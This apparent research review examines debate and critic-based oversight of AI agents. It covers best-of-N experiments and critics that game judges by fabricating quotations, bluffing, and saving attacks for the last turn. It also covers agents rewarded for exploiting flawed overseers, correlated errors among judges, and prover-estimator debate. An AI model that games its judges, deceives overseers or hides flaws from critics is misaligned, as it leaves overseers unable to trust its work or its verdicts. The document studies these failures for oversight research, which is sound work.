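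For each question, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, and the same model wrote 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each of its critiques and answered yes or no when asked if the solution was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes". In versions with a rebuttal, the agent also wrote 20 replies to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500, so the main results cover only 28. The group had picked questions that the agent usually failed but sometimes got right.

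With all of these outputs in hand, the group could calculate the effect of best-of-N exactly. Rank a question's $N$ solutions from worst to best by score. If $n$ draws are made with replacement and the highest-scoring one is kept, the solution with rank $k$ wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2% chance of being selected from a single draw, 18% from ten and 33% from twenty. For the critic, selection instead favours critiques that lower the score. The group first applied this selection pressure to the critiques, averaged the resulting scores for each solution, and then applied selection pressure to the solutions.

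On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, selecting for the unaided judge's approval raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual grid puzzles, selecting for the unaided judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and adding the critic and rebuttal raised it further.

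On these two tasks, the debate also helped more than letting the agent think longer when it wrote its solutions. The third task was proving theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A critic reduced gaming there too, but a rebuttal made results worse, and extra thinking helped the agent more than the debate did.

On average, choosing the strongest of ten critiques made almost no difference on any task. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, because the noise in its method grows with the pressure on the critic and could hide a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy once there was any critic.

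The average also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, mostly by finding a specific input on which the program failed. On another question, even the best critiques didn't include such an input, and selecting among them made the results worse.

One of those five questions asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. The agent guessed a formula from a single example. A weaker critique tested the formula on a tree with one centre and two tips, calculated an answer of 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tested the same tree, calculated an answer of 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's score fell to zero. The formula was wrong, but both critiques had miscalculated.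 The walk reaches one tip in one step, returns to the centre in another and then needs three more on average to reach the other tip, which makes 5.

A follow-up analysis separated the effect of averaging extra critiques, which makes each solution's score less noisy, from the effect of searching them for the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, while searching helped very little except on the programming questions with a rebuttal.

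This may explain part of the conflict with Kenton and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment averaged its ordinary critic's effect over 50 critiques of each solution, whereas a solution in the DeepMind training runs normally gets one critique. Best-of-N is especially sensitive to noise because it picks the solution with the highest score, which may be high by luck. Ordinary training can average out some of that noise over many steps, but a noisy critic may still slow learning.

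The amount of pressure probably matters more. By the formula Gao and colleagues used, best-of-20 moves the agent's outputs only about 2 units of KL divergence from where they started, far less than a long training run usually does. A frozen critic might handle every kind of solution the agent already writes but fail once training teaches the agent to write new kinds. The two results would then describe different stages. A fixed critic would help at first, but only one that kept learning would continue to help.

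Arcadia Alignment's stronger critic also wasn't co-trained with the agent. It wrote several critiques for each question and picked the most damaging one, but it didn't learn from one question to the next. Its failure to help is therefore weak evidence about a critic trained against a changing agent for thousands of steps.

The frozen critics may have differed in quality too. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it recognizes correct answers better than the judge does. Sonnet 4.6 probably did so on many of these questions when the judges were weak, but Kenton and colleagues don't say how good their frozen critics were at spotting errors. Training one agent against a strong frozen critic and another against a co-trained copy of it would answer the question much better than either set of results does.

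### Paying the agent to exploit its overseer

The agents in these experiments gamed the judge only when training happened to reward this. In 2025, other researchers directly rewarded an agent for gaming the judge. They used a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which the agent sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words most similar to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The agent's true score is the number of good words guessed.

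The overseer, a simple program standing in for the judge, estimated this score and supplied the reward. The researchers gave it known flaws. The negligent version ignored two of the four bad words, while the biased version considered all four but greatly underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue.

In some runs, the agent listed the good words it was aiming for, and a critic trained alongside it could claim that the program would guess a particular bad word before one of them. The overseer then checked that claim. In half of the runs, the agent also earned a bonus whenever the flawed overseer gave it more credit than a flawless one would have. If an oversight method still works with this bonus, it is less likely to be working only because the agent hasn't found the loophole.

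The researchers trained agents based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also ran a program that searched a handful of possible clues and then chose the targets and critiques that would earn the most reward. The table gives the true scores.

| Overseer's flaw and source of clues | No critic | No critic, with bonus | Critic | Critic, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent, trained agent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
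| Biased, trained agent | 2.69 | 1.46 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Negligent, search program | 2.16 | 1.12 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Biased, search program | 2.24 | 1.16 | 2.25 | 1.16 |

With the negligent overseer, the bonus made the trained agent lose more than a full point when there was no critic and almost nothing when there was one. The researchers designed the game so that a critic could fix this flaw, by having the overseer always check a bad word properly once the critic named it. The result therefore confirms that a trained critic can learn to name the right word, but it doesn't show that real judges respond so well to criticism.

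When the overseer had no flaws and there was no bonus, adding a critic also lowered the agent's score from 3.29 to 2.95, even though the agent trained for twice as many steps with the critic. The critic could still mislead the agent's training by failing to raise an important objection.

With the biased overseer, having to list target words explains the trained agent's improvement better than the critic does. With the critic, the bonus lowered the agent's score by only 0.20 points instead of 1.23. But agents that had to list their target words without a critic scored 2.38 with the bonus, almost the same as the 2.40 with a critic. When the search program chose the clues, the critic gave no protection. It could direct the overseer to a dangerous word, but the overseer would underrate the word again.

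## When the critic games the judge

Approval gaming can also move from the agent to its critic, which may learn to win the judge's verdict by exploiting the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

### Why an unfounded objection pays

The critic earns $1-r$, where $r$ is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to the agent. This reward doesn't depend on whether the agent was right. If the critic finds nothing wrong with a solution and says so, all eight votes probably go to the agent and the critic earns 0. If it makes up a quibble that turns one vote against the agent, it earns 0.125. If the quibble turns no votes, the critic still earns 0, so it does no worse than if it had reported no flaws.

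The critic's incentive to game the judge grows as the agent improves. Once about three quarters of the agent's solutions are correct, as in the DeepMind debate runs, the critic can earn reward by pointing out real errors only in the remaining quarter.

The critic can also tailor its attack to the solution, and in a debate with a single critique, it speaks last.

A one-sided reward can make a critic too aggressive even when there's no judge to fool. In preliminary experiments, *Critique-RL* (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter critic advise a fixed model on revising its answers to school mathematics problems. Rewarding the critic for getting wrong answers corrected made it push harder for changes, which put more right answers at risk. A different reward made it too conservative, so it encouraged the model to leave its answers alone.

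### What the critics learned to do

When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit in preliminary runs, critiques grew much longer. The critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and the agent's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all the main results come from runs with these limits.

Critics with a word limit often conceded early in training but rarely later. They learned to point out steps that the agent had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. They also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

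In one transcript, the agent had to find every $x$ for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4, and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution and made the answer wrong. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The default prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt were equally adversarial. Training on the reward overrode the prompt, as it did for agents prompted to give wrong answers.

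When the team weakened the judge, the critic mostly stopped discussing the mathematics. It fabricated quotations from the agent's solution, falsely claimed that the agent had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had been instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws in correct solutions too. In runs with a rebuttal, the agent also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

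In the smaller experiment with open models, the critic in the longer debate learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the agent could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject correct solutions more often, but the change was slower and smaller than with the weak judge.

The researchers blame the critic's one-sided reward and the fact that it speaks last. The DeepMind results fit the second explanation, since the longer debate ended with the agent's rebuttal and the extra turn helped the weak judge. But the two experiments used different models, judges and problems, and nobody has run the same debate twice and changed only who speaks last.

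### Why the agent can improve while the judge gets worse

In the open-model experiment, the agent kept improving as its judge got worse, because training rewarded each attempt only relative to the average for the same problem. How much an agent can still learn this way depends on how differently the judge treats correct and wrong attempts.

Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's attempts at a problem are correct, and the judge accepts correct attempts at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The average reward is $pt + (1-p)f$. Training credits each attempt with its reward minus this average, so a correct attempt gets, on average,

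$$t - \big[pt + (1-p)f\big] = (1-p)(t-f)$$

and a wrong one gets $-p(t-f)$. What counts is the gap $t-f$, however low both rates are. The MCC formula contains the same gap, so a judge's MCC is a better guide than its accuracy to how much an agent can learn from it.

The table below assumes eight attempts at each problem, four of them correct, and one yes-or-no verdict on each attempt. When all eight verdicts agree, every attempt's score equals the average, so that problem provides no training signal.

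| Approver (invented numbers) | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Judge's accuracy | Gap in points | Problems that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge alone | 95% | 85% | 55% | 10 | 43% |
| Critic with mostly real objections | 90% | 40% | 75% | 50 | 2% |
| Critic with harsh, often unfounded objections | 30% | 5% | 63% | 25 | 20% |
| Critic that nearly always wins | 5% | 1% | 52% | 4 | 78% |
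| Critic that hurts good work more | 10% | 20% | 45% | −10 | 27% |

With the harsh critic, the judge rejects 70% of correct solutions, so its verdict on any single solution is unreliable. But the gap is still more than twice as large as with the lenient judge alone, so the agent can learn more.

Judges can be that lenient. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with the model itself as judge and no critic. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers, so a correct answer was at most 8 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one.

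Learning slows when the critic wins so often that the verdicts stop varying. In the fourth row of the table, the agent learns nothing from nearly four in five problems. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, helps somewhat, because two rejected solutions can still have different vote counts.

The last row is worse because the gap is negative, so training pushes the agent towards wrong solutions. This could happen if good work, such as a careful repair, gives the critic more to attack.

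A critic that nearly always wins would explain why an agent stopped improving, but not why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a length limit. The critic's attacks may have hurt correct solutions more than wrong ones. Or the agent's part of the training may have given the model little more to learn from, while the critic's part kept changing the model they shared. Nobody has established whether either happened.

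### Is a dishonest critic harmless?

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a lying critic because users never see its critiques. They add that one can view the critic's advantage as debate working as intended, since the agent has to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

Their runs with a critic told to mislead the weak judge offer some support. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. Further training didn't correct this, but the agent still learned about as well as usual.

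It is hard to know when this will hold. In the table, the judge accepts 17.5% of all solutions when the critic is harsh and 15% when the critic hurts good work more. A developer without ground truth would see similar approval rates in both cases, although the agent is improving in one and getting worse in the other.

A dishonest critic also harms anyone who relies on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that, after debate training, developers could sometimes run the full debate on a deployed agent to catch undesirable behaviour. Suppose 95 of every 100 actions are good, and the judge behaves as it does with the harsh critic in the table. The judge would reject about 66 good actions and 5 bad ones, and people would soon ignore its warnings.

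Sharing a model with the critic, as in the DeepMind runs, may also harm the agent. Training the critic against the weak judge taught the shared model to fabricate quotations. The team's worry about the wider effects of rewarding an agent for tampering with tests applies here too. The model might fabricate quotations only when prompted as the critic, but the team did not check this, since it measured the deployed role only by its accuracy at mathematics. Training a separate critic and discarding it afterwards would avoid the problem.

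A critic that can win by bluffing has less reason to look for real flaws, so the agent may keep flaws that an honest critic would have exposed.

### Limiting the critic's words

Word limits are the best-tested remedy. In the DeepMind runs, a critic or rebutting agent lost reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit, though its private reasoning could be any length. Training and the agent's peak accuracy were similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the agent's accuracy stayed stable.

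Short critiques work well for a flaw that the critic can state in a sentence or two, like the unattainable minimum in the earlier transcript, but much less well for one that takes several steps to explain. To show that a repair corrupts old customer records, a critic might have to explain how the program used to store names, what the new code does when it reads one, and why the damage appears only after the next save. If the critic reaches the length limit before it finishes, the judge may reasonably treat the objection as an unsupported claim.

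Kenton and colleagues accept that the limits could stop a critic from explaining subtle errors. Strong optimization pressure might even lead an agent to favor such errors, since a critic limited to 150 words can't fully explain a flaw that takes 300. The word limit would then give the agent a new way to get flawed work approved. No experiment has tested for this.

Long critiques can be good. The search procedure that McAleese and colleagues used for CriticGPT produced longer, more comprehensive critiques with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Human rankings of critiques helped guide that search, whereas the DeepMind critic only had to persuade a judge biased toward length.

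Letting debates end in a draw might have given the critic an alternative to attacking a good solution, but that variant failed in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs.

### Changing the rewards and the order of turns

The researchers who trained open models proposed heavily penalizing the critic whenever the agent shows that an objection is unfounded. If a bluff earns the critic 0.125 on average before any penalty and is caught half the time, a penalty above 0.25 would make bluffing a net loss on average.

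Someone still has to decide which objections are unfounded. The agent can't, because it would gain by calling every objection a bluff. If the judge decides, the penalty depends on the same judge that the critic has learned to fool. The penalty could also discourage true objections. Suppose it is 0.3, and a true objection to a subtle flaw earns 0.1 on average before any penalty. If the judge mistakes more than a third of such objections for bluffs, the critic does better by keeping quiet.

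A simple program could at least catch fabricated quotations by searching for them in the agent's solution, much as a tool verified the debaters' quotations in the 2024 story experiments. This check would take little compute, but it wouldn't catch false claims that don't quote anything.

The same researchers also suggested having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The critic then couldn't save its attack until the agent can't reply. But the critic would still get more reward for an unfounded objection than for an honest concession, and it could still tailor its first critique to the solution.

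Developers could also give the critic only one turn. Elasky and colleagues found that, with debaters that hadn't been trained on debate, most of the improvement in the judge's verdicts came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals neither helped nor hurt much. If this also holds during training, removing the critic's second turn would lose little. Nobody has yet tested simultaneous closing statements or penalties for unfounded objections in training.

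### Checking what the critic claims

The most thorough remedy is to reward the critic only for objections that prove true. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short biographies and computer programs. The critic reads the agent's output and names one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or a test case that a program will fail. An external validator checks the claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the agent gets the opposite.

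In the notation from the start, the agent now faces

$$\max_a \min_c R(a,c)$$

where $R(a,c)$ is 0 if the validator confirms the fault and 1 otherwise. A false objection can't lower the agent's reward, however persuasive it sounds, so long as the validator is reliable.

For the biographies, the validator checked that the statement appeared in the text and compared it with Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues used 120 people for training and 50 others for testing. When an 8-billion-parameter agent wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact during training reached 87% but used almost six times as many checks. Training on an ordinary reward model's score reached 72%.

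In the first rounds, the agent's factual accuracy fell slightly, because the critic hadn't yet learned to find errors and many of its objections were minor or wrong. Accuracy then rose as the critic improved.

The team also tried the method on a 4-billion-parameter agent with a frozen critic, and with a validator that gave random verdicts.

| Training (average per biography) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
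|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the agent ended up slightly worse than it started, so the benefit came from the validator's reliability and not just from having an opponent.

Wu and colleagues call the frozen critic's high score superficial, because the agent achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. That seems a little harsh, since the agent also made the fewest errors and some readers would prefer a shorter, more accurate biography.

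Their coding experiment supports co-training more clearly. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34%, as the agent learned to avoid them. With a co-trained critic, the share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the agent's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one. These gains are small, but they support Kenton and colleagues' claim that the critic has to keep learning.

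*RefCritic* (2025) also used checkable answers to reward critics, both for judging mathematics solutions correctly and for giving feedback that helped another model improve its solution. The feedback did improve the solutions, but the researchers didn't use the critics' verdicts to train an agent. In principle, developers could train an honest critic on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. Whether it would stay honest there is untested, especially if it then trained on a judge's verdicts.

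An external check works only for faults that something other than the judge can confirm. If the critic reports that a repair leaves José's name blank, a program can run the code to check. If it reports that the repair will be hard to maintain, no test can settle it, and the critic could fool a language model asked to decide, just as it could fool the judge.

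## Flaws the critic cannot find or cannot get believed

Even with a critic that never bluffs, bad work can be approved. The critic may miss the flaw, notice it but fail to persuade the judge, or be sure that something is wrong without being able to tell where. Training would push an agent to exploit whichever of these failures its approver is most prone to, and the bad work would look different in each case.

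### A critic helps only if it knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic's knowledge matters, without training any models. A strong model solved a problem. The same model then acted as critic, reading the solution and choosing whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. For comparison, the solver argued for its own solution with no reply. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 grid puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2.

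The team scored the judge by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share of the judge's rejections that were deserved with the share of wrong solutions it rejected. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for correct solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task | Solver and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
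|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are within the noise. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge got a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

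The successes and failures differed in how well the critic classified solutions compared with a judge that saw only the solution. In the two failures, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or just 0.7 points better. The solver's lead over the judge doesn't explain the pattern. On code, the smallest Qwen judge trailed its solver by 13 points and gained nothing, while the larger one trailed by under 9 points and gained a lot.

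Where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. So it took on most of the critic's knowledge and presumably its errors too, which were mostly endorsements of wrong solutions rather than invented faults. The team cautions that this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings.

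During training, a critic would object even when it has found no flaw. If it misses the flaw in a bad solution, its objection is the same sort of quibble it raises against good ones. The bad solution then scores about as well as good work, so training doesn't discourage it. If it is also easier to write, the agent will produce more of it.

### Models make the same mistakes

Much therefore depends on whether the critic overlooks the same flaws as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the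 time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and size. When one model's answers were used to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that separates shared mistakes from shared competence:

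$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would if they had the same accuracies but erred independently. For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.46.

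Nine judge models, working without an answer key, gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

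Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, some of them frontier models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$ are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges this comes to about 3.5, which matches the team's estimate. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about 2.2 independent ones.

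In the earlier example of an agent and a critic that each overlook 20% of flaws, between 4% and 20% escape both, depending on how strongly their oversights are correlated. A correlation of 0.21 gives about 7%. At that level, the critic would at first catch most of what the agent misses. Training then favors the flaws in that 7%, because they go unpunished.

These studies count wrong answers and wrong verdicts on fixed questions, so they provide little direct evidence about a critic reading someone else's work. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are only correlations, because nobody knows how to make one model less like another without making it worse.

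### What a critic gains from sharing the agent's weights

A model can catch some of its own mistakes, because checking a solution is a different task from writing one. This matters for Google DeepMind's training runs, where the agent and critic were one model and the risk of shared mistakes looks highest. The solvers that Elasky and colleagues tested got 60% to 74% of the problems right, but as critics they classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. If they had approved every solution they wrote, their accuracy as critics would have been no higher than their solve rate.

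Sharing weights also gives the critic the agent's knowledge, which an outside critic lacks. If the agent has learned that a library function fails on old customer records and does not disclose it, the critic has learned it too. Shared weights also keep the agent and critic roughly evenly matched throughout training, as Irving and colleagues wanted.

The critic and the agent aren't perfectly matched, because the critic reads only the agent's visible answer and not its private reasoning. Some flaws are also easier to plant than to find. A person can multiply two large primes, but an exact copy of that person, given only the product, may never recover the primes. A capable agent could in principle hide a flaw in the same way.

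A critic with the agent's weights should therefore be good at exposing faults the agent knows about and poor at exposing those it doesn't. The gaming that remains would consist of sincere errors. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a date format is safe for old records. The agent uses it, the critic finds nothing wrong, the judge approves, and training makes the agent use it more. The customers' records end up wrong even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

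A critic from another developer would catch some of these errors. Goel and colleagues found some evidence that differences between models help in training. When they fine-tuned strong models on weaker models' labels, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model gained more if the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy. However, an outside critic doesn't know everything the agent knows, and it won't automatically improve as the agent does. It will also have less to add if models' mistakes keep converging as the models get better.

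The other remedy is to consult evidence other than a model's opinion. Because a panel of judges may all accept the same false statement, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when the panel's agreement is untrustworthy and sends those approvals to be checked against evidence. An approver could treat an agent's actions similarly, for instance by running the code whenever the critic raises no specific objection.

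### Knowing that a solution is wrong and getting the judge to agree

A critic can also find a flaw but fail to convince the approver. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To test whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, they froze the agent and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers.

In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems outside its training set. In the other version, it earned reward for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, by defending right solutions and refuting wrong ones. Its reward rose here too, but slowly. The model could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble convincing the judge.

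The two rewards aren't on a common scale, so the experiment doesn't measure how much knowledge failed to reach the judge. The team, which didn't study the transcripts, suggests that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or may have stuck to its first impression.

A judge whose votes are noisy needs a different remedy from one who is stubborn. Suppose each of the judge's votes has an 80% chance of going to the agent after a weak critique and a 70% chance after a better one. With eight votes on each critique, the better one earns a higher reward only 57% of the time, and otherwise it ties or loses. A critic could still learn from that, but it would need many examples, and more votes per critique would speed up the learning. If the judge is stubborn, the chance is 80% after either critique, so extra votes don't help. Only a different judge, or a different way of presenting the argument,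 would help.

A critic also seems to make some judges check less for themselves. Elasky and colleagues examined the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges that heard both sides had done so in at least 91% of the verdicts examined. In the other two, the share fell when a critic was added, from 82% to 31% for the smaller gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. These judges tended to summarize the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. But in these two pairings the critic knew no more than the judge, so better checking alone might not have produced a gain.

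In the successful pairings, the judge adopted nearly everything the critic knew, which seems at odds with the slow learning at Google DeepMind. But the models and tasks were different, and the critics had no stake in the verdict. They could agree with the solver, so their disagreement was informative. When a critic attacks every solution, the judge can learn only from the content of the attack.

If the weak point is that the critic knows about errors but cannot convince the judge of them, gaming would shift toward errors that sound right to the judge, or that the judge could confirm only by solving the whole problem. A developer might be able to detect this without an answer key, because the critic's private reasoning would often identify an error in work that the judge then approved, and the number of such cases would grow as training continued.

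Skipping the argument and using the trained critic's verdict has two drawbacks. The critic learned to classify from true answers, which developers lack on the tasks that most need an approver. Once frozen, it would also be one more fixed judge for the agent to game.

### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

Sometimes a critic has good reason to think a piece of work is flawed but can't point to the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

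Suppose an agent has rewritten a payment system and argues in 100 steps that the new system behaves exactly like the old one. One step is wrong. The critic has seen many such rewrites and is confident that this one fails, but all the steps look equally sound to it. If it challenges one step, the judge will spend an hour checking that step and, 99 times out of 100, find nothing wrong. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have even a 50% chance of finding the error.

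The judge can't simply take the critic's word that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a rewrite that works, and an honest argument for a complicated system may also need 100 steps, so the two cases look almost identical to the judge.

The earlier debate about counting primes avoided this difficulty only because the proof assumed that Bob had unlimited computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example, due to Barnes, in which a Bob with realistic computing power cannot find the flaw. Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both players can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but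 whichever range he picks almost certainly contains no factor, and Alice then splits it into smaller ranges.

The agent needn't intend this. If errors in long, intricate work escaped notice more often than errors in short work, training would reinforce long, intricate work. Gaming would then mostly take the form of large changes in which each part looks fine by itself. Wen and colleagues saw something like this without a critic. After training, their model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic. The agents that Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic mostly took shortcuts instead, but it may be harder to hide a step in contest mathematics than in a payment system.

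### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed way to handle flaws the critic cannot find. The critic (the estimator) only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be sound, rather than find the flaw as it must in an ordinary debate. The agent (the prover) has to show that these estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new payment system matches the old one. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
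2. Alice declares that Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She also splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles the subclaims for the moment, which gives an answer to the main claim. If that answer departs from Bob's earlier number in the direction Alice declared, she gains and he loses. If it departs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
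5. Alice picks one subclaim and the two repeat the process on it. At the bottom, a human judge rules on the last claim directly, and that ruling replaces the random draw.

In each round, Alice's reward is

$$w \cdot s \cdot (z - \hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is Bob's estimate for the claim in question and $z$ is 1 or 0, depending on the draw or the judge's ruling. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if Alice called the estimate too low, $-1$ if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, so that the judge's ruling counts most.

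Suppose Alice defends the faulty 100-step argument in ten blocks of ten steps. Bob is sure that exactly one step is wrong but doesn't know which, so he gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a block, and Bob gives each step in it a 99% chance. She then picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, and the judge checks the step. Taking the last round's weight as 1, she gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. If she doesn't know where the error is either, the step is sound 99 times in 100, so her average gain is zero even though Bob never found the flaw.

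### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can also use this tactic dishonestly, by giving the same estimates when all 100 steps are right. An honest Alice then gains 0.01 every time, while the dishonest Alice averaged zero. Training would need on the order of a hundred debates to detect such a small difference, so the protocol saves little over checking every step.

Arguments like this are fragile because one bad step ruins the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest player can find a stable argument. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If ten steps must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. If instead the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have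 to be wrong for the claim to fail. In that case $\rho$ is only 4, however many studies there are.

With $d$ levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her average to

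$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Apart from that error, Alice can earn the full amount only by being right.

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. With five levels ($d = 5$), the drug studies need about a thousand debates, and a case where every block has ten steps that must all hold needs about 100,000.

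Only the honest player's guarantee needs stability. If Alice has a correct argument but no stable way to present it, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her case from a false one. An agent trained this way would learn to avoid unstable arguments, including correct ones. In the payment example, it would do better to supply many overlapping tests, so that its case didn't depend on any single test. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and the paper suggests leaving those to proof-checking software.

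### What the theorem leaves open about trained models

Nobody has yet reported training language models with this protocol. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training would work. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power, so the paper says the procedure "cannot be run". Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training finds a Bob nearly as good.

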